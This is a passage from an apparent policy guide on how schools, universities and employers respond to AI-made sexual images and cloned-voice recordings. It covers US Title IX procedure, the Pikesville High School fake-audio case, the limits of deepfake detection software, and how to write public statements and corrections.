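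The sheriff and the superintendent defended the school in a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, 2025). They said that staff had contacted parents during the day, had no evidence of the images and saw no sign of coming violence, so staff had no reason to delay dismissal. The girls' report had not led to a search. According to the statement, the images came to light after pupils posted a video of the fight on Facebook, people demanded punishment for those who had hit the boy, and detectives sought warrants for phones and accounts.

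Keeping the boy off that bus would probably have changed the outcome, and the school didn't need an image or a finding of guilt to do so. Staff could have asked his parents to collect him, or kept his phone in the office until the bus had gone. The images might still have spread, and the two pupils might have clashed the next day, but the deputy would have had an evening to investigate. He could have asked Snapchat to preserve its records, since US law requires providers to keep existing records for 90 days if the police ask, even without a warrant. Getting a warrant that day would have been harder, because the girls had only second-hand accounts.

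The school could not ignore that the girl had slapped the boy, urged others to join in, then punched and stomped on him. But she had no disciplinary record, and the hearing panel expelled her on the day the sheriff charged the boy. The panel, too, could have limited the harm by suspending her briefly for the assault and postponing the question of expulsion until detectives had finished investigating.

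Instead she spent more than ten weeks out of her school. Her father said she skipped meals and stopped doing schoolwork before he found her treatment for depression and anxiety. The district then wanted to keep her at the alternative school for 12 more weeks because she had missed assignments. KPEL reported that the board overruled the district but the expulsion stayed on her record, and that her lawyers planned to sue in federal court. The district would not tell them whether it had disciplined the boy, citing pupils' privacy.

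### What US federal law requires

Title IX, a 1972 law, bans sex discrimination in schools and universities that receive federal money, and sexual harassment can count as discrimination. After a court struck down the 2024 version of the regulations, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced on 31 January 2025 that it would enforce the 2020 version. Schools should therefore check the date of any advice they use. For example, *Reducing Harm to Students From Deepfakes*, a guide from the insurer United Educators, states that federal regulations specifically cover fake sexual images, but this appears to describe the 2024 rule.

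The 2020 rule covers unwelcome conduct so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies someone equal access to education. A fake sexual image that half a year group has seen could well meet that test, but one that a boy made at home and showed nobody might not. The school must also have had substantial control over both the accused person and the setting, which clearly includes a school bus but may not include a weekend group chat. When a complaint falls outside the rule, the school must dismiss it under Title IX but can still act under its own code of conduct.

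A school must respond once anyone tells an employee about sexual harassment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recipient's response to sexual harassment* (2021) requires the school to offer the victim supportive measures, such as a changed timetable, counselling or a ban on contact, whether or not she files a formal complaint. The measures should not unreasonably burden the accused pupil. A different bus home is a small burden, so a school in Thibodaux's position could have arranged one without a formal complaint.

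A school must follow the steps in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grievance process for formal complaints of sexual harassment* (2020) before it may discipline someone for sexual harassment. At Hillcrest High, an invented school, the steps might run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The school offers the girl supportive measures |
| 3 | Her mother signs a formal complaint. If the family will not, the school's Title IX coordinator can |
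| 4 | Both families get written notice of the allegation and the process |
| 8 to 15 | An investigator, after further notice, interviews the boy, the girls and the witnesses |
| 17 | Both families get the evidence and have 10 days to respond |
| 29 | Both families get the investigator's report, at least 10 days before any decision |
| 39 | A decision-maker who is neither the coordinator nor the investigator, having put each side's written questions to the other, sends both families the same written decision |

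Either family can appeal. The two 10-day periods alone take 20 days, so under the rule a principal cannot expel a pupil within a week, even if angry parents demand it. A school can use emergency removal to act sooner, but only if an individual assessment finds that the pupil is an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety.

The school must presume that the boy is not responsible until it decides. It may use either "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, or the stricter "clear and convincing evidence" as its standard of proof. Suppose two pupils say a boy showed them the image on his phone, and he says his brother had borrowed the phone. Under the first standard, the school could find against him if it believed the witnesses and the brother denied it, but under the second it might also want a message or payment record. The school must use the same standard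 for pupils and employees, so if a staff contract requires the stricter one, the school must use it for pupils too.

The rule entitles both families to inspect the evidence, but a school that has saved the image cannot lawfully send them a sexual picture of a child. A written description avoids this problem. Questions about the girl's sexual history, such as whether she has ever sent a real nude, are almost always prohibited.

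A formal complaint also gives the victim a right to know the result. Both sides receive a written decision, which must state the findings and any sanctions on the accused pupil. A girl who only tells a counsellor has no such right and may never learn the outcome, so staff should explain the formal route to her parents in the first few days.

According to The Pregnant Scholar's *Department of Education resolutions fall to a new low* (2026), the department's civil rights office resolved no sexual harassment complaints under Title IX in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Families can sue the school instead, but showing that it responded clumsily is usually not enough. Under a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, they must show that the school knew of severe harassment and was deliberately indifferent to it.

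Two former pupils of Syracuse High School in Utah are trying to meet that test in a lawsuit they filed against their district in October 2026, which involves both real nude pictures and fakes. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) reports their allegation that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". They also allege that the school offered them no support and never told them what its investigation had found. No court has ruled on these claims.

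### Working alongside the police

Police and prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a pupil committed a crime, while a school decides whether he broke its rules. The Lafourche officials made this distinction in their statement. A school can therefore discipline a pupil whom the police never charge, and shouldn't treat the lack of a charge as proof of innocence.

The 2020 rule lets a school pause its process for a police inquiry if it gives both families written reasons. The pause should have an end date. In the Lancaster case, waiting for the court would have left the victims without a school decision for nearly two years after parents went to the police.

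The school can ask the officer which pupils it may interview, what findings the police can share and when they should next speak, for instance in two weeks. The supportive measures continue in the meantime. An officer should not normally sit in on a school interview, because the pupil's answers could become evidence against him and his lawyer may tell him to stay silent.

### State law and the DEFIANCE Act

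State laws and school codes cover much of what Title IX leaves out. In July 2025 Illinois legislators added the creation and distribution of AI deepfakes to the state's definition of cyberbullying. Schools had until 1 July 2026 to update their policies, set suitable discipline and start teaching pupils about the misuse of AI, according to *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026). One principal added the terms "artificial intelligence", "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy, while another left hers unchanged because she thought "cyberbullying" already covered them. Explicit wording is safer because a pupil's lawyer can't then argue that the policy never mentioned AI.

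The Center for Democracy & Technology's model policy defines deepfakes and sets out the consequences, which may include a felony charge. It also names the adults pupils can report to, and provides for support and help with removing the images. These provisions matter most to a victim, and a school that only adds "deepfakes" to its list of offences will not have them.

When US public schools discipline a pupil outside Title IX, the Supreme Court still requires them to tell him the charge, explain the evidence if he denies it and hear his side before suspending him for up to ten days. Longer exclusions require further steps, usually a hearing. Schools have less authority over what pupils do online at home, but the court indicated in 2021 that they may still act against serious bullying or harassment of particular people.

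Most people who make or share fake sexual images can now be prosecuted. United Educators counts 49 states with penalties for this conduct, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing such images a federal crime. Victims still have no federal right to sue over fake images. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would create one. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image without consent, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 where there was also sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and courts could add more. The ten-year limit for suing would not start before the victim turned 18, so a girl who found an image of herself at 14 could sue until she was 28.

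CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had stalled in the House, which had still not voted by early December. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. It would mainly help victims sue classmates and other individuals, so it would not replace Title IX claims against schools.

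### How severely to treat a young offender

Schools have several possible responses, and most cases need more than one.

| Response | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Gives the victim a quick break from the pupil | Ends within days, often with no plan for his return |
| Expulsion | Means she no longer meets him at school | Moves him to another school, perhaps without warning its pupils |
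| Prosecution | Brings warrants, court supervision and sometimes money for counselling | Takes months or years |
| Restorative meeting | Lets him hear the harm and agree on rules before he returns | Can put pressure on her to forgive |
| Education | Reaches pupils before they make an image | Does little for someone already harmed |

Kristin Woelfel, who co-wrote the report on the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2024 survey, said that schools focused on severe discipline and almost entirely neglected prevention and support. The survey found that 15% of pupils knew of a fake sexual image of someone connected with their school. Only a third of pupils thought their school was good at catching those who shared fakes. Langreo reported that 60% of teachers had not heard of their school or district sharing a procedure for real or fake intimate images. Woelfel made much the same criticism of schools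 in August 2026.

Newer surveys show that pupils still encounter these images, but the surveys differ too much to show a trend. Thorn found that one in eight young people knew a victim, and United Educators cites a finding that 11% of US children aged 9 to 17 know a peer who has made such an image. The number of AI-made abuse images reported to the national tip line rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to an AP report (Hollingsworth, 2026). That count covers images from every source, so it is a poor measure of the problem in schools.

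The first argument for severe punishment is that the victim did nothing wrong, yet if the boy stays, she is the one who changes classes or leaves. Some offenders also do far more than make one reckless picture. The Lancaster boys had 60 victims and, the families allege, carried on for months after the first tip. A school that lets such a pupil return quickly puts other girls at risk and signals to other pupils that the offence is minor.

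Deterrence is a weaker argument for harsh penalties. Woelfel thinks pupils may be less inclined to make an image if they know they could face the police, which is plausible but untested. Research on crime in general, including a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, finds that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the punishment. By that reasoning, easy reporting and prompt inquiries should deter pupils more than the threat of expulsion.

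The main argument for restraint is that young people change. In 2016 Michael Caldwell pooled 106 studies of more than 33,000 young people who had committed sexual offences and found that about 5% were known to have committed another within roughly five years. The true rate must be higher because victims don't report every offence, and the studies included few if any young people who had made AI images. Still, most of those studied did not seem to be starting a criminal career.

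Sending young people to court may make some of them more likely to reoffend. In 2010 Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials, involving about 7,300 young people, that compared formal juvenile court processing with diversion or release. Court processing did not reduce later offending and on average slightly increased it. The trials mostly concerned less serious offences, so they support diversion more strongly for a boy who made one fake image than for a boy who made hundreds.

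Expulsion carries similar risks. Hollingsworth and Brook note that suspended or expelled pupils are more likely to get lower grades, drop out and be suspended again. This is partly because schools more often punish pupils who are already struggling. But the girl in Thibodaux, who had no disciplinary record, fell behind within days of her removal.

Restorative meetings have some support from a trial. Researchers at RAND randomly assigned 44 schools in Pittsburgh to adopt restorative practices or carry on as before. After two years, the restorative schools lost fewer days to suspension and their teachers rated the school climate more highly, but arrests did not fall and younger pupils' academic results were worse. The programme dealt with ordinary misconduct, which is very different from a case where a girl would have to face the boy who made a fake nude of her.

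Jeff Wardle, an Illinois principal, holds "reentry meetings" where suspended pupils and those they harmed talk before sharing a classroom again (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). He uses them even when the police are involved. In cases of fake sexual images, the victim should be free to refuse, send a letter instead or stop the meeting, and the suspended pupil's return should not depend on whether the victim agrees to meet. Under Title IX, a school may settle a harassment complaint informally only if both sides consent in writing.

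Education has the least dramatic effect but reaches the most pupils. A 2019 review by Gaffney and colleagues found that school programmes cut cyberbullying by roughly 10 to 15%. Lessons on nudify apps may be more or less effective than that, but they take only a few hours a year. A useful lesson covers what victims go through, the relevant law and whom to tell.

A school can combine these findings by separating the pupils at once in every case, to protect the victim, and deciding the penalty later according to what the boy did. A 13-year-old who made one picture, showed it to a friend and admitted it the next day might get a short suspension, a meeting with his parents, counselling and a ban on contact with the girl. A 17-year-old who made pictures of a dozen girls, sold them or threatened to post them is a continuing danger, and the school should consider removing him even if the court is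 lenient. In both cases the victim should hear the result from her named adult before she hears it from other pupils.

### The University of Hong Kong

Universities deal with adults, and the law may leave more to their own rules. In February 2025 a peer discovered that a law student at the University of Hong Kong had more than 700 indecent AI-made images of women, according to The Standard's *HKU faces criticism over lenient punishment for student*. He had made them with free online software and photographs from social media. The images showed 20 to 30 women, including classmates, childhood friends and teachers from his secondary school.

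The university sent him a warning letter, demanded a formal apology and changed some classes to help the students affected. The case became public in July, when three people who said they were students there posted an account of it. CBS News reported outrage at the perceived leniency. Ma and Yiu's *Hong Kong student AI porn case sparks law review pledge* reported that victims wanted the disciplinary committee to review the case and asked for "more permanent and substantial" consequences. The territory's leader told the university to deal with the matter seriously, and the privacy commissioner opened a criminal investigation. The university then said that the warning letter had not ended its own inquiry, according to The Standard's *Warning issued but AI porn case probe ongoing*.

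Hong Kong has no specific offence of making such images. According to *LCQ2*, the government's January 2026 reply to a legislator, publishing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, carries up to five years in prison. Misusing someone's personal data can also be an offence. If the student only made and kept the pictures, the criminal law offered little recourse. By contrast, a 2025 Act in England and Wales makes it a crime to create or request such an image of an adult without consent.

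The university could have done more than send a letter, despite the gap in the law. A code of conduct can forbid what the criminal law allows, and a committee can suspend a student or delay a degree. The university's worse mistake was probably letting the women believe that the letter was the final outcome. If it was a first step, the university should have told them so when it sent the letter and given a date for the next step. The student was also entitled to a fair hearing, which public anger does not provide.

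According to the legislator's question, the privacy commissioner had taken no further action because no victim was willing to provide information. A university can make it easier for victims to come forward by offering them a lawyer, accepting one written statement for both inquiries and assuring them about who will see their names. The legislator also asked whether universities must report such cases to the police immediately. The government replied that it reminds universities to treat suspected offences seriously and cooperate with investigators, but it did not announce a duty to report.

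American universities have less freedom to set their own procedures. For a formal Title IX complaint, the 2020 rule requires a live hearing at which each side's adviser may question the other side and the witnesses. Either party can ask to take part by video from a separate room. The university should tell a victim about the questioning before she decides whether to file.

### When employees are targeted

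A fake sexual image of an employee can amount to workplace harassment. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers with 15 or more staff. The conduct must be severe or pervasive, a lower bar than Title IX's "severe, pervasive and objectively offensive". If a colleague is responsible, the employer is liable when it knew or should have known of the harassment and failed to act promptly. Most US courts apply a similar test when the harasser is a customer, patient or pupil. Since October 2024, British employers have had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment.

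*Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, which did not involve AI, shows how a court may treat a false sexual picture. In 2018 Lillian Carranza, a police captain, learned that officers were passing around a photograph of a topless woman and claiming it was her. She asked the department to tell staff it was not her, but senior officers declined. A jury awarded her $4 million in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2025, although no one had sent her the picture directly.

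The victim should decide whether staff are told about the image, although managers may reasonably fear that an announcement will send more people looking for it. An employer can offer her a notice to all staff, a message to her department only, or no message, and draft the words with her. It should order employees to stop sharing the image, keep the suspected person away from her without cutting her pay or duties, and appoint an investigator outside both chains of command. The investigator can usually keep one restricted copy of the image if the victim is an adult and consents, but keeping an image of a child would be unlawful.

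Pupils also target teachers. The images in Thibodaux showed two adults as well as eight girls. A school has duties to a targeted teacher as her employer, as well as its duties to pupils. It should offer her paid time off, help getting the images removed and a named manager, and should move the pupil out of her class until it reaches a decision. If it moves her instead, pupils may conclude that she did something wrong. She should not take part in the investigation, mark the pupil's work or have to describe the image to his parents.

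Sometimes the offender is a school employee. Hollingsworth reports that prosecutors in Texas charged a fifth-grade teacher with using AI to make child sexual abuse images of his own pupils. A school that suspects an employee should call the police before the employee learns of the suspicion, then follow police instructions about how to handle the employee's work computer and accounts. Title IX allows the school to put the employee on leave while it investigates, but not to settle the matter informally.

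If a teacher under investigation offers to resign, the school should still finish its inquiry, report him to the body that licenses teachers and refuse to give a reference that hides why he left. US federal law bars school employees from helping a colleague find another school job when they know, or have good reason to believe, that he committed sexual misconduct with a pupil or another child.

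## Checking and answering fake recordings of staff

When a recording of a head teacher insulting pupils starts to spread, the employer cannot tell at first whether it is real, and so whether to discipline the head teacher or protect them. Parents want an answer the same day, but proof can take months. The best-documented case comes from a public high school in Maryland.

### Pikesville High School

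In December 2023 Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, was looking into a $1,916 payment. The athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had authorized the payment to his roommate, a basketball coach, supposedly for coaching girls' soccer. Eiswert had also talked to Darien about not renewing his contract, according to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), an account of the court hearing.

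Prosecutors said that Darien bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office. On the evening of 16 January 2024, two teachers received the resulting clip by email from an account that police later tied to Darien. In it, a voice like Eiswert's disparaged Black pupils and Jewish families. The Baltimore Banner reported that one teacher told police she had forwarded it to the media and to a pupil who she knew would spread it quickly. An Instagram account with 261,000 followers posted it.

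| Date | Event | Time since the clip went public |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Police interview Eiswert, who denies making the remarks, suspects AI and names Darien. The district removes him from the school | Same day |
| 23 January | The head of his union tells the school board about threats and a police presence at Eiswert's house | 6 days |
| March | Outside experts tell a newspaper that the clip is almost certainly AI-made. The district has announced no finding | About 7 weeks |
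| 25 April | Police arrest Darien and announce that the recording is not authentic | 14 weeks |
| 7 January 2025 | Eiswert sues the district and Darien | Nearly 12 months |
| 28 April 2025 | Darien accepts a plea deal and gets four months in jail | 15 months |
| Autumn 2025 | The parties settle the lawsuit on undisclosed terms | About 21 months |
| 10 November 2026 | A federal judge sentences Darien to 20 years in a separate case | Nearly 34 months |

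Police consulted two academics about the clip. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content, to which someone had later added background noise for realism. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had manipulated the audio and spliced several recordings together. Detectives seized Darien's phone but could not unlock it for nine months, so the arrest must have rested on other evidence, such as the email account, the school's network records and the academics' findings.

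Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove the case but does not admit guilt. The plea covered a single misdemeanor, disrupting school operations, which carries at most six months. Newsday reported that his original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reported that the 20-year sentence was for sexually exploiting eight boys aged 14 to 17 and was unrelated to the recording.

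Eiswert had worked for the county's schools for 27 years. He received death wishes and never returned to Pikesville as principal. He now runs a middle school in the same county. After the plea, he told reporters that he was slowly rebuilding his career.

The clip also disrupted the school. So many angry people phoned the front desk that parents struggled to get through about ordinary matters. Teachers who thought the clip was genuine feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one took sensitive calls in a parked car. Although the clip was fake, their worry about secret recording was justified, because Darien had used a private conversation to make it.

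### The checks, in order

In the journal *Business Horizons* in 2023, Lucas Whittaker, Kate Letheren and colleagues urged managers to adopt a playbook for "synthetic media", meaning images, audio and video made with AI. They took the idea of a written incident response from cybersecurity. Their early proposal had no evidence from a real incident that it worked. It was also meant for managers in general, so an employer still has to add specific checks for a recording of one person.

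The investigator should start with the earliest copy, because each app that passes a recording along may compress it and strip out data about when and how someone made it. At Pikesville this was the attachment in the teachers' inboxes, not the Instagram post. Whoever holds the message should leave it where it is and let IT export it whole, since forwarding can lose the technical lines that record which account sent it. (If the recording is sexual and shows a child, the ban on copying applies and the police must collect it.)

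The next task is to trace who posted the recording by asking everyone who received it who sent it, when, and whether anyone told them to look for it. The last question matters because the teacher who forwarded the Pikesville email did not mention Darien until police confronted her. An employer can also search its own network records without a warrant. Police said Darien had used the school's network in December and January to search for AI tools. Such searches are weak evidence on their own, since plenty of teachers make them, but stronger alongside an email account linked to the same person. Usually only the police can get an account owner's identity from an email provider, so the employer should report the case on the first day.

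The accused person should hear about the recording from a manager that day, with a union representative or colleague present. The manager asks whether they said any of the words in any setting, who might have recorded them, and who has a quarrel with them. If the recording mentions an event or reveals a location, the manager can compare it with calendars, door records and the memories of anyone supposedly in the room. Many clips contain nothing to compare, but the Pikesville recording included the names of staff, including Darien's nickname, which suggested that whoever made it knew the school. Eiswert's suspicion about who made it turned out to be correct, but a guilty person also has reason to blame an enemy, so the employer should treat an accusation as a lead.

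Then someone looks for the source material. If someone spliced together a real speech, finding the original lets people hear the words in their proper order. For a video, searching with several still frames may turn up footage with the same clothes and background but different words. A voice clone is harder to trace. A three-minute video of Eiswert had been online since 2018, but Darien cloned his voice from a recording that nobody else had. A recording may therefore be fake even if nobody can find its source.

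Forensic analysis comes last because it is slow and costs money, and because the other checks produce material that helps the analyst. The employer sends the analyst the earliest file and undisputed recordings of the person, ideally made in the same room. The employer asks whether there are signs of AI, editing or re-recording, how sure the analyst is, and what could change the analyst's view. An employer might aim to finish the first three checks on the day the recording appears and the search for source material within two more days, and allow several weeks for the analysis.

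Meanwhile the person may need to stay away from work for their own safety, as Eiswert probably did. The employer should call this paid leave, state in writing that it is not a finding of guilt, and review it every week so that the person knows when to expect the next decision.

### How well detection software works on recordings

Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, ran the Pikesville clip through five detection programs. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% certainty and the fifth with 74%, The Baltimore Banner reported in March 2024. Ben Colman's company, Reality Defender, also judged it almost certainly fake, and thought someone had played it through a speaker and recorded it on another device to disguise its origin. Both men said they could not be completely sure. Lyu doubted that a court would accept such an analysis without other evidence.

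The newest comparison of audio detectors is a leaderboard run by Podonos, which tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine, and keeps the answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe the 29 October 2026 release, which covers 28 systems. They work for Neural Defend, which came first, but Podonos did the scoring. The table shows some of the results.

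| Detector | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Reality Defender (accepted 83% of the clips) | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free) | 58.6% | 0.4% |

The top-scoring system made three errors in 4,524 clips. But nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would score about 50%, so a school that tries a free tool may learn nothing. Colman had told the Banner that his company's methods could be 99% accurate, but Podonos measured the company's product at 71%. That does not undermine his verdict on the Pikesville recording, which people as well as software had examined, but a buyer should not rely on a vendor's own figure.

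Even the best scores on this leaderboard come from easy material. The genuine clips are clean readings from public speech collections, and the clips average about five seconds. Podonos converts them to six file formats but does not add background noise or re-record them through a speaker, as someone apparently did with the Pikesville clip. Vendors can also see their result before deciding whether to publish it, so some poor results may be missing.

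Detectors do worse on fakes from real life. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of online fakes on which free detectors' scores halved, no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The best commercial products have improved since then, but so have the voice generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the collection lacks fakes from the generators released in 2024 and 2025. Detectors have the same problem with images and video. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test on political deepfakes from social media, found neither academic nor government detectors effective enough.

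### What a score can settle

A high score is a good reason to pay for a proper analysis and to delay any disciplinary decision, but it cannot identify who made the recording. A low score is weaker evidence, because noise or re-recording can hide the traces that the software looks for. It also does not rule out ordinary editing. If someone cuts a genuine recording so that "I would never say" becomes "I would say", the result contains no synthetic speech. Agreement between several programs is not independent confirmation if their developers trained them on similar material. Three of Lyu's five programs came from his own lab.

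The score also does not give the probability that the recording is fake, which depends on how common fakes are among recordings of this kind. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, and employers run it on 100 damaging recordings of staff.

| Fakes among the 100 recordings | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Chance that a flagged recording is fake |
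|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

A clip that triggers the same alert is probably genuine in the top row and very probably fake in the bottom one. No one knows the true proportion of fakes, but the earlier checks help an employer judge which row is closer to its own case. The bottom row is a better guide if the clip first came from an anonymous account, the people supposedly present remember no such conversation and a colleague had just threatened revenge. If three colleagues say they heard the remarks, the clip may be even more likely to be genuine than the top row suggests.

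### Genuine recordings called fake

An employer can also make the opposite mistake and clear someone who really said the words. Listeners seem to be growing more suspicious of real speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge clips in an online game and compared the results with those of a similar 2021 study. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Part of the fall may be because the newer study drew its genuine speech from more recent collections. The players also knew that about half the clips were fake, which would make them more suspicious than a parent listening to a phone message.

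This suspicion lets guilty people dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. A 2024 study by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a politician's false claim that the story was fake. The claim won back some support when the evidence was written, but did little when it was a video. The experiments did not test audio clips, and head teachers don't have loyal voters as politicians do, but the results suggest that a bare claim of "AI" will persuade some people if nobody checks it.

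Police can also mistake a genuine recording for a fake. In 2021 officers in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a mother of making deepfakes of girls on her daughter's cheerleading team, including a video of one girl vaping. Outside experts thought the video was probably genuine, and prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation, although a jury later convicted the mother of harassment. By then news outlets around the world had reported the case as a deepfake.

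The employer should therefore put a denial through the same five checks as an accusation. If someone claims a recording was made with AI, the employer can ask for their calendar, the names of others who were in the room and permission to record a sample of their voice. Refusing is not proof of guilt, and a union may advise it, but an innocent person usually gains from helping. Managers should also prevent reprisals against whoever made a genuine recording. A nurse who records a surgeon abusing a patient may have broken a rule or even a recording law, but if the hospital calls her evidence fake without checking it, other nurses will be less likely to report abuse.

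If the checks don't show whether a recording is real, the employer should say so and base its decision on its other evidence. A school can't fairly dismiss a teacher over a recording that it thinks is as likely to be fake as real. It can still look into whether pupils or colleagues have made similar complaints.

### The first hour

The first statement should contain only what will still be true if the recording turns out to be genuine, and equally if it turns out to be fake. For a school, it might read:

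> A recording is circulating in which a voice that sounds like a member of our staff makes offensive remarks. We do not yet know whether it is genuine. The member of staff has told us they did not say these things. We have contacted the police and will write again by 5 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have nothing new. Please do not share the recording. If you received it before 8 a.m. today, keep the message and tell the school office who sent it.

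If the person has not yet answered, the school leaves out the third sentence and says that it is speaking to them. The statement should not attach the recording, link to it or repeat the insults. Staff should get the statement a few minutes before parents do, and whoever answers the phone needs one line to read out and a phone number for reporting threats.

The superintendent's message on the first day at Pikesville met part of this standard. In *January 17, 2024, Community Update*, Rogers (2024) wrote that the recording was "allegedly" of the principal and that the district could not confirm its "veracity". But she also called the statements "deeply disturbing" and promised not to tolerate disparaging remarks, and she did not mention that the remarks might be fabricated. A parent could easily have concluded that the district believed the recording. By contrast, the Baltimore Jewish Council,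 which had good reason to be angry, held off commenting because the clip seemed odd, according to Jmore's *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal as Racist* (2024).

### Later statements and corrections

The district then said little that could help Eiswert. Its next detailed update, Baltimore County Public Schools' *January 30, 2024, Staff and Community Update* (2024), covered counselling and interim leaders and repeated that the statements did not reflect the school system's values, but did not mention his denial. According to K-12 Dive, his lawsuit alleged that the union had told the district about experts who thought the clip was fraudulent, and that the district failed to correct the record. The case was settled before any court ruled on this. The district may have feared harming the police inquiry, but it could have said in one sentence that Eiswert denied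 the remarks and that their authenticity was in doubt, without telling Darien anything the newspapers had not already reported.

Once an employer has established that a recording is fake, it should say so in the first sentence of a message to everyone who received the earlier ones. The message should briefly explain how the employer knows and name the cleared person if they agree. After the arrest, Rogers (2024) reported in *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update* that Darien had used AI to make the recording. She did not state outright that Eiswert had never said the words, and she added that the district was exploring administrative changes. If a recording is genuine, the employer should say so and share as much of the outcome as employment law allows.

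Many press officers worry that a denial will spread the fake to people who have never heard of it. In 2020 Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick ran three experiments with 1,718 people, some of whom learned of a false claim only from its correction. A week later, those people believed the claim no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. This is somewhat reassuring, but the claims were short written statements, and the finding may not hold for a shocking recording of a teacher whom people know.

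The harm from delay is clearer. Walter and Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that corrections reduce the influence of false information without removing it. Corrections work less well when people have already encountered the claim several times or when the correction comes late. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky have since found that even when people knew a video confession was a deepfake, it still influenced their judgement of guilt. This fits the comment by the judge in Darien's case that a good part of the community would always see Eiswert differently.

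The employer should therefore answer quickly, but only where the recording has reached. If 40 employees have heard it in a group chat, a message to those 40 is enough, and a press release would make more people aware of it. Once a local page with thousands of followers has posted it, the employer should respond publicly, because staying silent no longer protects anyone. The employer should not declare a recording fake on the first day just because a trusted colleague denies it. If the recording turns out to be real, parents will have less reason to believe the employer's next denial, which may be true.

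### Doctors in fake advertisements

Fake videos of doctors usually sell something, and the people who make them may never have met the doctor. In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who specializes in children's health, that he was appearing in videos on TikTok. The 14 videos were made from footage of his real talks. In one, the fake version of him described an invented menopause symptom and recommended a supplement. The Guardian and the fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in December 2025 that TikTok at first told him some of the videos did not break its rules, and took six weeks to remove them all.

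When a video shows a doctor endorsing a product, the employer can skip most of the checks, because the doctor knows whether she endorsed it and any contract will settle the question. The urgent risk is to patients. In December 2024 the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne warned about fake videos that showed one of its diabetes specialists promoting a supplement and criticizing metformin, a standard diabetes drug. A patient who stops taking metformin on that advice can become seriously ill.

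A hospital should warn the doctor's patients first, by text message or letter, and then put a notice on its website. The warning should put instructions before the explanation: "Do not stop or change your medicine because of a video. Dr Lane does not sell or recommend any supplement. If you have already stopped, call this number today." It should name the product, because patients may remember that better than the video, and include a still only if a large label covers it. Receptionists, the hospital pharmacy and local family doctors need the same text. A nurse can ask callers what they have taken and since when.

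To get the videos removed, one member of staff lists every address, account and date, saves copies and reports each video separately as both impersonation and a fraudulent advertisement. The 48-hour rule for sexual images in the United States does not apply, so the platform may take weeks, as TikTok did. Other routes may be faster:

- If the fake uses the hospital's own film, the hospital can send a copyright notice, which US law gives platforms a strong reason to act on.
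- The medicines regulator can act against the product, and in Britain the Advertising Standards Authority takes reports of scam advertisements.
- The bank or payment company that handles the seller's sales may close the account.

New copies often appear under other names, so someone should search for the doctor's name and the product every week for a few months, including in the public ad libraries that some platforms keep.

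The doctor should not have to do this work alone between clinics. The hospital can give her a named contact and a signed letter stating that the videos are fake, which she can send to patients, journals and the medical regulator before anyone complains. She should also tell her professional insurer. If buyers who feel cheated threaten her, the hospital should report it to the police, take her direct number off the website and have someone else open her messages.
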